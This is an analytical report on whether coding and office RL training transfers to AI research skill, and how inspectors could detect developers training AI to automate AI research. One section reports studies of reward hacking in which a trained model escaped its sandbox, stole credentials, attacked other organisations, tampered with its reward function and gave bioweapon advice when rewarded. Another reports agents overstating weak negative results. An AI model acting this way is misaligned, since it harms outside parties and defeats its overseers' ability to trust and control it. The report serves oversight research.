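Training can improve a model's coding even when none of the tasks involve software engineering. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, also at Surge AI, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

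The trained model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, up from 37.5%. It added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416, and reread less of what it had already seen. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that long office tasks taught it to keep track of a goal, gather the relevant facts and check the result, which programmers also have to do.

The experiment has important limits. Before RL, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful transcripts from a stronger model, so RL may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers trained one model once, and did not train another on an equal amount of software work for comparison. The net gain was about 42 of 731 problems, but the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved.

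Even so, the result complicates the work of an inspector who sorts tasks by subject. If practice with spreadsheets and calendars can improve a model's programming, practice with programming could plausibly improve its machine-learning research, since those two skills are much more closely related.

How far skills carry over depends partly on what RL adds to a model. Mehta and colleagues cite work by Yue and others, who argue that much of the improvement from RL on reasoning tasks comes from making a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. On that view, any long and demanding task might help a model use what it learned about AI research in pretraining, but coding practice would not supply research skills that pretraining had left out.

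### From research tasks to other research tasks

For comparison, some studies train models directly on research tasks. Zhou and colleagues, whose small artificial datasets made RL on machine-learning tasks practical, trained models on 848 invented tasks and tested them on 22 real Kaggle competitions. The large relative gains described earlier come from small counts. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model won medals in 5 competitions, up from 3, the 14-billion-parameter model in 5, up from 4, and the 30-billion-parameter model in 6, up from 3.

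Their grader mostly rewards engineering. Up to 0.4 of a possible 1.0 points is for a valid submission in the required format. The other 0.6 depends on how many of four score thresholds the submission passes. A language model sets these thresholds for each task by running baseline methods of varying complexity on the same data. The thresholds can reward a good choice of method, but the agent never has to decide which research question is worth pursuing.

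Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, found a cheaper way to train on such tasks. Instead of running each program that the agent writes, they ask a language model to predict how well it would score. The prediction can be wrong in two ways:

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

To correct for this, they actually run the programs in about 10% of the groups of attempts. They use the real scores to adjust the predictions, and give these groups more weight when the predictions are unreliable. Training was three to four times faster than ordinary RL and worked at least as well. The resulting agents, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, beat open-weight agents with 48 and 120 billion parameters on benchmarks the smaller agents had not trained on.

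After practice on research tasks, small models outperformed some much larger general-purpose models, which have usually had a lot of practice with code. In the Kaggle study, the 8-billion-parameter model won as many medals as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is indirect evidence that research tasks teach something that broader training misses. But the small models may mainly have learned the routine of this kind of test, since the share of competitions in which the 30-billion-parameter model produced a valid submission rose from 68.2% to 100%.

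Neither study includes a version of the model trained on ordinary software tasks, and neither does the study by Cai and colleagues, whose imitation-trained models improved on three research benchmarks. Combining these gains with Surge AI's to calculate the fraction would be misleading, because the models and tests are different. The middle row of the table, where coding teaches part of the job, fits the evidence best, but the size of that part is unknown.

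### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kaggle competitions and speedruns give the agent a number to improve, but much of AI research does not, and agents do considerably worse there. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without such a number in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

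The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in model credit, GPU time for experiments, and web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, and one scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they dismissed their best ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

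Other AI systems reviewed the drafts during the work and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and none of their reviews recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats to the text in response, but fixing the faults required redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

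Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay about the study, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on recursive self-improvement, and say they sought out collaborators who did not all share it. The scores were low enough that reviewer bias probably does not explain the rejections. But newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

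Earlier models had similar weaknesses. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) tested models including Claude 4 and GPT-5 and found that they showed promise in research that was mainly coding, but struggled with long-term decisions, were impatient, and managed resources badly. The same faults in a newer model suggest that judgement has improved more slowly than engineering, although the two studies used different tasks and so can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

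### Why judgement might lag

The lag in judgement has two main explanations. Judgement may not transfer well from coding and other tasks with clear answers, or developers may not have trained their models for it yet. In the second case, the failures are weak evidence of what training could achieve.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong coding models, but neither could turn its engineering into a publishable result. This suggests that coding practice does not readily produce research judgement. Some evidence suggests that judgement is also hard to train directly. When Si and colleagues used RL to improve a model's research ideas, the average idea got better but the best ideas did not.

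Good judgement is much harder to reward than good code. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that nobody really knows how to train research taste, because evidence about whether an idea is good is scarce and arrives long after someone proposes it. The essay predicts that developers will first improve skills that are easy to grade, such as fixing bugs and running experiments.

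*MLRC-Bench*, a benchmark based on machine-learning competitions, found that ideas a language model judged innovative did not reliably perform well. Using a language model as the grader in RL is a shortcut that could therefore teach a model to propose ideas that sound original, whether or not they work.

The shadow evaluations suggest what a better grader would cost. Surge AI's coding run used 13,824 rollouts (108 steps of 128). If each had been a six-day research project with a $3,000 budget, the run would have cost up to about $41 million. A frontier developer might be able to afford that, but finding experts to review nearly 14,000 papers would be harder, and each round of scores would take almost a week.

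Some of the agents' faults seem to come from a lack of practice. A model trained mostly on tasks lasting minutes or hours could easily rush a six-day project and leave its budget unspent. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about the paper's length and how to divide their time, and Mehta and colleagues found that coding RL can make a model better at meeting every stated requirement. More training on ordinary tasks might fix those faults, but it is less obvious how such training would teach an agent that a negative result from a tiny dataset is not worth publishing.

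Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how the two models were trained. If their developers already used many research environments, the failures would suggest that such training does not yet work very well. If they used few, lack of practice becomes a more likely explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether more targeted training would help. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first approach.

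For now, an inspector can draw a similar conclusion from either explanation. A developer that wants a model with good research judgement will probably have to train for it deliberately. Tasks that reward choosing experiments well, or abandoning a failing idea in time, would therefore be stronger evidence that a developer is training AI to do AI research than tasks that reward faster code.

### How much engineering alone could speed up research

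A model may make a developer's research much faster even if it lacks good judgement. The LessWrong essay argues that people can supply the ideas while AI systems write the code, watch the experiments and look for anomalies. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the system card, OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the model, does not mention this.

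Kapoor and Narayanan expect such gains to be limited by the slowest part of the work, a principle called Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of research by a factor of *s*, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose engineering becomes 100 times faster. Research as a whole then goes about twice as fast if engineering makes up half of the work, and about nine times as fast if it makes up 90%. These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that engineering and the rest of the work can't overlap.

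If inspectors are trying to detect a fully automated researcher, research environments that train judgement are worth looking for, because a model without judgement would struggle to do research on its own. For inspections meant to control the pace of AI progress, engineering skill alone may be enough to cause concern, and a model can probably learn much of that skill from ordinary coding tasks.

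### What 80 flawed environments taught a model

Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from the tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Anthropic used RL to train a model of the same class as its Opus models in 80 real environments where models had cheated during earlier training, or where reviewers had found that they could.

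*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to cheat during training and then behaved badly in situations far from its training tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The paper reports that the model never carried out unauthorised attacks before this training. The trained model was also willing to interfere with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward it.

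The model appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They had also deliberately used a higher concentration of flawed environments than a normal training run would. In the cybersecurity tests, another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment does not show that the attacks would have worked on real systems.

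The experiment's most important limit for questions about AI research is that it shows a motive spreading rather than a skill. The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score, which carried over to new settings. The model may already have had most of the hacking skills it needed. A motive could spread widely even if a skill such as research judgement does not, so the result is only loosely related to whether training on coding tasks can produce an AI researcher.

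It does show that a model can learn things its list of training tasks would not suggest. An inspector who read only the instructions for the 80 tasks would have had little reason to expect attacks on outside organisations. Even someone who found the flaws in the graders might have predicted only more cheating on similar tasks. According to Qi and colleagues, it was very hard to tell from ordinary tests of the finished model's behaviour that anything was wrong.

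Anthropic had seen a milder case in February, during the training of a model called Mythos Preview. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, and the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

Training can also carry over less than a developer expects. Nearly all of Claude 4's training for good behaviour used ordinary conversations. This had been enough for earlier models that people mostly used for chat, but Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says it was not enough once the models began to use tools and act on their own. When Anthropic repeated a smaller version of the training to check, harmful behaviour in tests of the model as an agent fell only slightly, and the improvement stopped early in the run.

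## What commercial coding and agent products already require

A developer with no interest in automating AI research still trains on many of the tasks it would use if it had that interest. In the earlier invented example, 10% of developers not pursuing an automated researcher used research environments, and finding such an environment multiplied by 8 the odds that a developer was pursuing one. If customers' needs raised that share to 40%, the same finding would only double the odds. The true share depends on what AI customers pay for and whether providing it requires special training.

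### What developers buy

In early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees described coding as a major source of demand. They expected rapid growth in office workflows, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating customer records in Salesforce. Mathematics may be becoming less important, partly because, according to one founder, its tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities.

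Recent deals fit this description. Halluminate, a nine-person San Francisco company, builds simulated finance work. Its chief executive claims that four of the top five closed-source AI developers in the US are paying customers and that annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Deeptune raised $43 million in March to simulate the work of accountants, customer-support staff and DevOps engineers, who keep software systems running (Fortune, 2026). A product head at Scale AI, one of the larger suppliers of training data, said in an interview that more than half of the company's training work involves RL, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

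Barber and Denain got most of the prices below from people they interviewed. They took the price of an ordinary website replica from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the computing cost from Mechanize, a company that builds software-engineering tasks.

| What a developer pays for | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 for complex software engineering |
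| Sole use of a task or environment | Roughly 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| A replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| A supplier contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, although exclusive deals and software replicas would reduce the number. Research tasks could be a tiny part of that budget, since 1% of it would buy 5,000 tasks at $2,000 each, nine times the 555 environments that Cai and colleagues generated. An inspector who knew only the total could therefore infer almost nothing about whether the developer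 was training AI to do AI research.

The market also excludes what developers build for themselves. Developers build in-house to keep their priorities secret, to use their own expertise in AI research, and to avoid paying suppliers' margins. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Because developers also save money this way, a shift in-house is only weak evidence that a developer has something to hide. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human-made training data, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) explains this as a way to rely less on suppliers and get more data for the same money.

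### Which tasks go into the training mix

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments by January 2026. They also describe what several developers buy or use, though some of this is their belief and the developers have not confirmed it. The table adds the Alibaba figure from Patel and AJ's earlier article.

| Developer | What it trains on or buys | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
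| DeepSeek, for its V3.2 model | Coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a website for sharing code | 24,667 tasks | Kourabi and Patel |
| Alibaba, for Qwen-3 | RL in many subjects | More than 20 domains | Patel and AJ |
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT Agent | Website replicas, where the agent practises finding its way around | Hundreds of sites | Kourabi and Patel |
| Anthropic | Mainly coding, with more computer use and biology | More than a dozen suppliers | Kourabi and Patel's belief |
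| Google DeepMind | Coding and computer use, "particularly ML related environments and tasks" | No figure | Kourabi and Patel |

DeepSeek's figure is the only count of tasks, and even that does not show what share of the training went to coding. Harder tasks usually need more rollouts. If a developer ran 16 rollouts on each of 24,667 coding tasks and 128 on each of 1,000 research tasks, research would make up 4% of the tasks but 24% of the rollouts. An inspector would need both counts to know how much of the training went to research.

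The entry for Google DeepMind is the most relevant to AI research, but "ML related" could cover anything from fitting a small classifier to improving the pretraining of a language model. Kourabi and Patel add that researchers on different teams do much of the buying, so even a purchase of research environments might reflect one team's interest rather than a company-wide plan.

Developers can also collect machine-learning tasks without looking for them. Kourabi and Patel explain how a public project, SWE-rebench, turns old code into training tasks, and they expect developers to use a similar method. SWE-rebench starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. A filter keeps those that solved a clearly described problem, changed more than one file and came with tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the system runs the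 tests before and after the original fix. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and the tests that passed before still pass. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the pull requests.

SWE-rebench's tasks are in Python, the main language of machine-learning research. A developer that applied the same filter to every Python project it could find would probably collect some bugs in machine-learning libraries, because those libraries are popular and well tested. An inspector should therefore expect a few such tasks in a large coding mix, even if the developer isn't trying to train AI to do AI research.

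The expected mix also differs by company. The Scale AI product head told Kantrowitz that some developers now focus on coding, others on business software and others on consumers, whereas a year earlier they had mostly pursued the same general ability. Machine-learning tasks would be less surprising at a company that sells coding tools than at one that sells a shopping assistant, so it makes sense to compare a developer's mix with its own products rather than with an industry average.

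### Who pays for each skill

The skills involved in AI research range from ones that almost every software company wants to ones with very few buyers outside AI developers.

| Skill | Example of a task | Who pays for the skill | Would a developer of ordinary products train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work and debugging | Repair a program until its tests pass | Almost any company that writes software | Yes |
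| Long tasks in large codebases | Add a feature across many files while the requirements change | Software companies; other businesses need similar stamina in office work | Yes |
| Machine-learning engineering | Improve the model that ranks search suggestions | Companies that run search, advertising or recommendation systems | Probably, to some extent |
| Faster GPU code | Rewrite a kernel without changing its results | Companies that train or run large models (inferred) | Plausibly |
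| Research on pretraining or RL methods | Find a better optimiser for language models | AI developers, and some companies that train their own models | Only if it wants to sell to such companies |

### Debugging and long tasks

Command-line and debugging tasks are standard products. Scale AI's *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, a preview of its catalogue, includes hard command-line tasks, repairs to real repositories, office work, desktop software and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). The preview lists nothing on machine-learning research. This is consistent with most buyers wanting general coding and office skills, but Scale AI also has unlisted tasks in production and builds others to order.

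Coding tasks are becoming longer and more like a programmer's working day. A founder told Barber and Denain that environments now include GitHub, a code editor and the task tracker Linear. Kourabi and Patel describe a task in which, halfway through the job, the model receives a Slack request to change a feature. Researchers running experiments also have to revise their plans when they get new information, so this training would be useful for AI research. But companies that employ programmers have an obvious reason to want it.

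Office work now also requires agents to work through long tasks. In August, Halluminate published a benchmark of 88 tasks in which an agent checks the details of a company before a client buys it. People who do this work wrote the tasks. In one, the agent must mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, and follow the latest instructions as the terms of the deal change. The best of the seven frontier models tested averaged 51%. The agents left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that later messages had replaced.

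An AI researcher that made those mistakes would waste a lot of experiments, so a developer that trained its model to avoid them for banking customers would also make it better at carrying out long research projects. Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that its environments have to become roughly twice as complex every six to eight months to keep challenging frontier models. At that rate, they would be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. An inspector should therefore expect very long and complicated rollouts in ordinary commercial training, and more of them each year.

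### Machine-learning engineering for search and advertising

Companies outside AI development also train models, and some want agents to improve them. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026), written by three Meta employees, describes agents that work on the model behind the suggestions users see when they tap a search bar. Meta is itself an AI developer, but this team was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to improve search suggestions.

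The agents worked in rounds. Claude first looked for ideas in the company's code and in published research, then chose seven changes to try. Seven parallel calls to the model wrote the code, one change each. The system trained all seven versions on 64 GPUs apiece, along with a control run that measured how much the results varied by chance. It scored each version with the formula

score = 0.3 × click NE + 0.7 × downstream NE

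where a lower score is better. NE stands for normalized entropy. In its standard form, this is the model's cross-entropy loss divided by the loss it would get from always guessing the average rate. Click NE measures how well the model predicts whether users will click on a suggestion, and downstream NE measures how well it predicts what they do afterwards. The engineers gave more weight to later behaviour because, in earlier experiments, it had been a better guide to how users responded to the finished product.

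The campaign lasted 31 days and used about 360,000 GPU-hours, ten times the rough estimate given earlier for generating a dataset of research transcripts. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $720,000. The agents completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 of the changes. The score improved from 0.661 to 0.639.

Many of the 325 changes may have been kept by chance. The agents kept a change if it beat the control run by at least 0.0005. The engineers set this threshold from the average difference between earlier control runs. If that means the average gap between two identical runs, and the gaps follow a normal distribution, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The agents kept 29.6% of the changes they tried. Li and colleagues advise readers to treat the 325 as decisions made during a search.

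The test on real users is better evidence. Over more than a week, people who got the new model searched 0.23% more often than those who got the old one, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. The new model also took longer to display its results, which the agents did not account for because their score didn't include it.

To an inspector, this campaign looks a lot like AI research. The agents edited the training code of a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. They changed its attention mechanism and judged the result by a kind of cross-entropy loss, as in the nanoGPT speedrun. An environment copied from this work would have training code, many GPUs and a grader that measures loss, which are most of the features that seemed hardest to explain innocently. The main difference is that the model being trained ranks search suggestions rather than generating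 text.

Other companies and teams have similar needs. Li and colleagues cite a comparable system at YouTube, where agents proposed and tested changes to a recommendation model and some of those changes went into service. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes agents that handle ideas, code, training and analysis for a live commercial search-ranking system. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues at Meta, 2026) attributes the demand to the number of models involved. An advertising business can have dozens of models, and testing one idea on one model takes a senior engineer days to weeks, so many models never receive ideas that have already worked elsewhere in the company.

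### Whether these customers need special training

Demand for a skill gives a developer a reason to train it, but customers may already get what they need from a general coding model. Meta's search team kept the same version of Claude and improved the software around it. An earlier version of the software gave the agents the full, disorganised history of past experiments, and about a third of their edits were malformed. The team replaced that history with a short summary and a list of failed ideas, and added strict rules for the format of each edit. The share of malformed output fell to 0.8%, and the share of successful experiments rose from 15.6% to 29.6%. The later campaign also had a different objective, so the software may not explain all of the gain. The team didn't test other models, and a better one might have helped as much.

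Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in their advertising work. They asked an agent simple questions about one model's configuration, metrics and infrastructure. It answered 68% correctly when it had a library of instructions and tools specific to Meta. A general machine-learning agent answered 16% correctly, and a language model with no machine-learning tools answered 8%. The test favours the specialised agent, because many of the questions can't be answered without access to Meta's own systems. It still shows that a customer can supply a lot of missing knowledge without retraining the model.

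So the share of ordinary developers that use research environments could be well below the share whose customers want machine-learning engineering. A company could sell a coding model to Meta's search team for years without building any tasks that involve training a model. But a developer competing for such customers would have good reasons to build some of these tasks, especially if its rivals' models were better at machine-learning engineering.

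Customers would probably pay for research judgement too. In Meta's first campaign, the agents tried and failed eight times to tune the optimiser, and kept trying until an engineer redirected them. In the later campaign, they reversed one harmful change only after 18 more experiments. They also found their best model well before the end and gained nothing from the remaining runs. Each of these mistakes wasted expensive computing time. Tasks that reward an agent for abandoning a bad idea are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of an interest in AI research than they seemed earlier, because a company that ranks search suggestions would also benefit from agents trained on them.

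Engineers at Meta still made the most important decisions. They chose the objective, suggested ideas when progress stalled, reviewed the final model and ran the test on users. Li and colleagues describe the engineer's new role as a "research director". A product for this market needs an agent that can run many experiments under supervision. A developer would have to go beyond that requirement to build an agent that chooses its own research questions.

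### Faster GPU code

The commercial case for kernel tasks is mostly inferred. Any company that runs large models could save money with faster GPU code, and Meta's search team could have used it to recover the speed its new model lost. Gao and colleagues also track how each change affects training speed, and their best set of changes raised it by 0.42%. But both projects had other goals, and faster code was a side benefit.

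AI developers have more to gain from better GPU kernels than almost anyone. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. If better kernels cut that bill by 1%, OpenAI would save $190 million in a year, enough to buy 95,000 tasks at $2,000 each. The same kernels might also reduce the cost of serving customers. A developer could therefore train a model to write GPU code just to save money, and this would also speed up the developer's research.

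An inspector could learn more from what the kernels do. A task to speed up the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change each weight, is useful only to someone who trains models. Meta's advertising teams also train models, so the task would be evidence of an interest in training models rather than in automating research.

### Research environments for sale

At least one supplier openly sells the kind of RL environments an inspector would look for. Preference Model, a start-up whose founders worked on Anthropic's data team, describes its business as "building automated ML research engineering". Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* (June 2026) seeks engineers to build RL environments that teach frontier models "the work of an ML engineer or researcher at a frontier lab". Their work would go into production training runs. Experience with GPU kernels is an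 advantage but not required.

The company claims to work with leading AI developers but does not name them. *Preference Model*, its profile on the job site Simplify, says the company has already built environments for several frontier developers. Both claims come from the company, which has a reason to advertise its customers. Still, together with Google DeepMind's reported interest in machine-learning tasks, they suggest that some developers buy research environments from outside, even though they have reasons to build them in-house.

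A buyer might want these environments so it can serve customers like Meta's search team. The job advertisement's wording makes that explanation less convincing, because researchers at a frontier developer do a lot of work that no search or advertising team needs. But the advertisement was written to attract applicants, and the tasks themselves may be more ordinary.

### Customers for research on training methods

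Research on pretraining and RL methods has a small but growing market outside the leading developers, because many companies want a model adapted to their own work. Kourabi and Patel describe start-ups, including Applied Compute and Adaptive ML, that use RL to train models for other businesses, often starting from Alibaba's freely available Qwen models. OpenAI has a similar service and a team that builds custom models for companies able to spend millions. An agent that could prepare data, write graders and diagnose failed training runs would be valuable to all of them. Most of this work applies known methods, so it would more easily justify tasks on running RL than tasks on inventing a better RL algorithm.

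Some customers go further and train their own models. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, began with other companies' models, then trained its own versions of openly available ones, and has since moved to pretraining at SpaceX. Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) use this history in *Investing in Mirendil* to argue that many companies would train models if they had the tools. They have a financial interest in this argument because their employer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, led the first funding round of Mirendil, a start-up that plans to sell such tools.

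Mirendil intends to train frontier models that are expert in AI research and development, and to sell access to them. Bornstein and Aubakirova say the training data must cover proposing experiments, writing and running code, interpreting results, debugging failures, improving kernels, managing computing power, comparing versions of a model, and deciding what to try next. These tasks make up nearly all of an AI researcher's job. The company raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026).

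If Mirendil succeeds, a developer could have an entirely commercial reason to train on every kind of research environment described here, because its product would be an automated researcher. Inspectors who want to control the pace of AI research would have as much reason to worry about this developer as about one that kept the same model for itself, so they could not dismiss the concern just because the motive was commercial.

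Large developers have a weaker commercial excuse for training AI to do AI research. Bornstein and Aubakirova say that most of them have built a research platform for their own use and have little financial incentive to sell it, because the buyers would be their competitors. They add that Anthropic released Fable 5 with blocks on advanced AI research, as well as on dangerous work on biological weapons and cyberattacks. If a developer prevents customers from using a skill, it can't easily claim that it trained the skill for them. An inspector could test such a claim by comparing the tasks in the training mix with the uses the product allows.

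The test has weaknesses. A developer may block a skill that its model picked up from ordinary coding practice, or one it plans to offer later to approved customers. The account of Fable 5 comes from investors in a company that hopes to sell what Anthropic withholds, and they do not explain how much research the block covers. Even so, if a company trained its model on many tasks about new pretraining methods but let no customer use it for that purpose, those tasks would need an explanation other than the products it sells.

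### Tasks built on the developer's own training code

A developer has little reason to train a model on its own pretraining code for the sake of outside customers, who never see that code and would have no use for much of what the model learned about its structure and tools. But Meta's experience shows that an agent does far better when it knows the systems it works on, so training a model to improve the developer's own pretraining program would directly prepare it for work on the next model.

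An innocent explanation for some of these tasks is that private code makes good training material. It is unlikely to have been in the pretraining data, so the model can't just remember the answer. Demand for it is high, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed start-ups just to get their repositories. An AI developer already owns a large, well-tested private repository that includes its training code. If it turned every past bug fix into a task, as SWE-rebench does with public projects, some tasks would involve pretraining. The graders would still be ordinary pass-or-fail tests, so the value of private code doesn't explain a grader that rewards a lower loss or a better RL algorithm.

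Developers also make heavy use of their own coding products. Barber and Denain note that companies such as Cursor can build training tasks from what users do, and a developer could do the same with its employees' sessions. If many of those employees are researchers, the tasks would include launching experiments, comparing training runs and looking for the cause of a sudden rise in loss. A product team could train on these tasks simply because its most demanding users had asked for better results.

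This explanation is believable, but the developer would still be training AI to do the developer's own AI research, even if it thought of the project as customer service. SiliconANGLE describes an effort at Anthropic to automate parts of its internal research with custom AI tools. Mirendil's chief technology officer helped launch that effort before he left Anthropic. At a company with such a programme, improving the coding product for researchers and automating their work are largely the same job.

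An inspector could still check whether the tasks look like a sample of what employees do. Ordinary sessions would also include billing software, website repairs and internal reports, roughly as often as people ask for help with them. If almost all the tasks came from pretraining and RL code, and the graders measured the quality of the resulting model, the set would be hard to explain as a by-product of serving employees.

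## What an inspector could see, and what the records leave out

To check whether a set of tasks looks like a sample of employees' ordinary work, an inspector would need the tasks themselves and some measure of how much training each received. Few outsiders have that access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways, from whistleblowers to automated code review, for governments to check compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research. None is specifically a review of RL environments. The nearest are reviews of the code and the data that developers use in training runs, and an environment could come under either because it contains both.

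### Power, chips and network traffic

An inspector outside a data centre can measure the power it draws and the data that passes in and out. During RL, the chips mainly generate rollouts and update the model's weights. Generating a rollout is almost the same work as answering a user, because in both cases the model reads text and produces more of it, one token at a time.

Rollouts probably take up most of the chips' time. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses, and training on that token takes about 6. But chips are inefficient at generating text, since they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Suppose they reach 5% of their maximum speed when they generate and 40% when they train (both figures are assumptions). The chip time per token is then proportional to:

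- Generating: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40
- Training: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

Generating rollouts would take 40 ÷ 55, or 73%, of the time. From outside, the run would look much like a service with many users. Network traffic might distinguish the two, since answers to users leave the building and rollouts usually don't. But developers also generate a lot of text that stays in the building when they test models or produce training data. Even an inspector who was sure the data centre was running RL could learn little from its power use and network traffic about whether the tasks involved spreadsheets or AI research.

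Monitoring equipment inside the data centre could record more. Scher suggests programs that classify what chips are doing from their power draw, memory use and the organisation running the job. These programs might separate training from the use of a finished model, but Scher expects most realistic definitions of forbidden research to be harder to enforce this way. Research experiments can also be very small. One attempt at the nanoGPT speedrun uses eight H100 GPUs, and Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than that.

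AI research can also speed up while total computing power grows at its usual rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration. An inspector who tracked only chips and power would probably have missed the acceleration.

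Many verification proposals concentrate on pretraining, which makes RL even harder to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on pretraining compute as a stand-in for limits on dangerous development, partly because understanding of AI safety is too immature for a better test. OpenAI recently published another pretraining measure, its models' loss before any RL. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it, although they are nearly three years apart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on the blog thezvi, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out.

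### Purchases, job advertisements and public reports

Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could use financial records to detect chip rentals and hiring. The same records could reveal a developer's contracts with environment suppliers. Some clues are already public, such as Preference Model's job advertisement, though it did not name the buyers. Even an invoice would rarely show how an environment's grader works or how much training the developer did with the environment. Purchase records also omit environments that developers build in-house, which may include most of their research environments.

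A developer's published reports can be more direct, but they may simplify what the company believes. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had much less reason to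 think so.

### Run logs

An inspector inside the company could start with the run log, which a training program writes as it runs. The log would normally include the name of each environment, the number of rollouts in it, and their length and scores. Developers can share at least summaries of such data with outsiders. METR says the material it received from Anthropic included metrics on RL and the amount of training compute used in each area.

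The inspector needs these figures because a research environment's share of training depends on how one measures it. In the earlier example, research made up 4% of the tasks but 24% of the rollouts. Research rollouts may also be longer. If they average 100,000 tokens and the coding rollouts average 20,000, research's share of the tokens is higher still.

| Measure | Coding | AI research | Research share |
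|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 24,667 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Rollouts | 394,672 | 128,000 | 24% |
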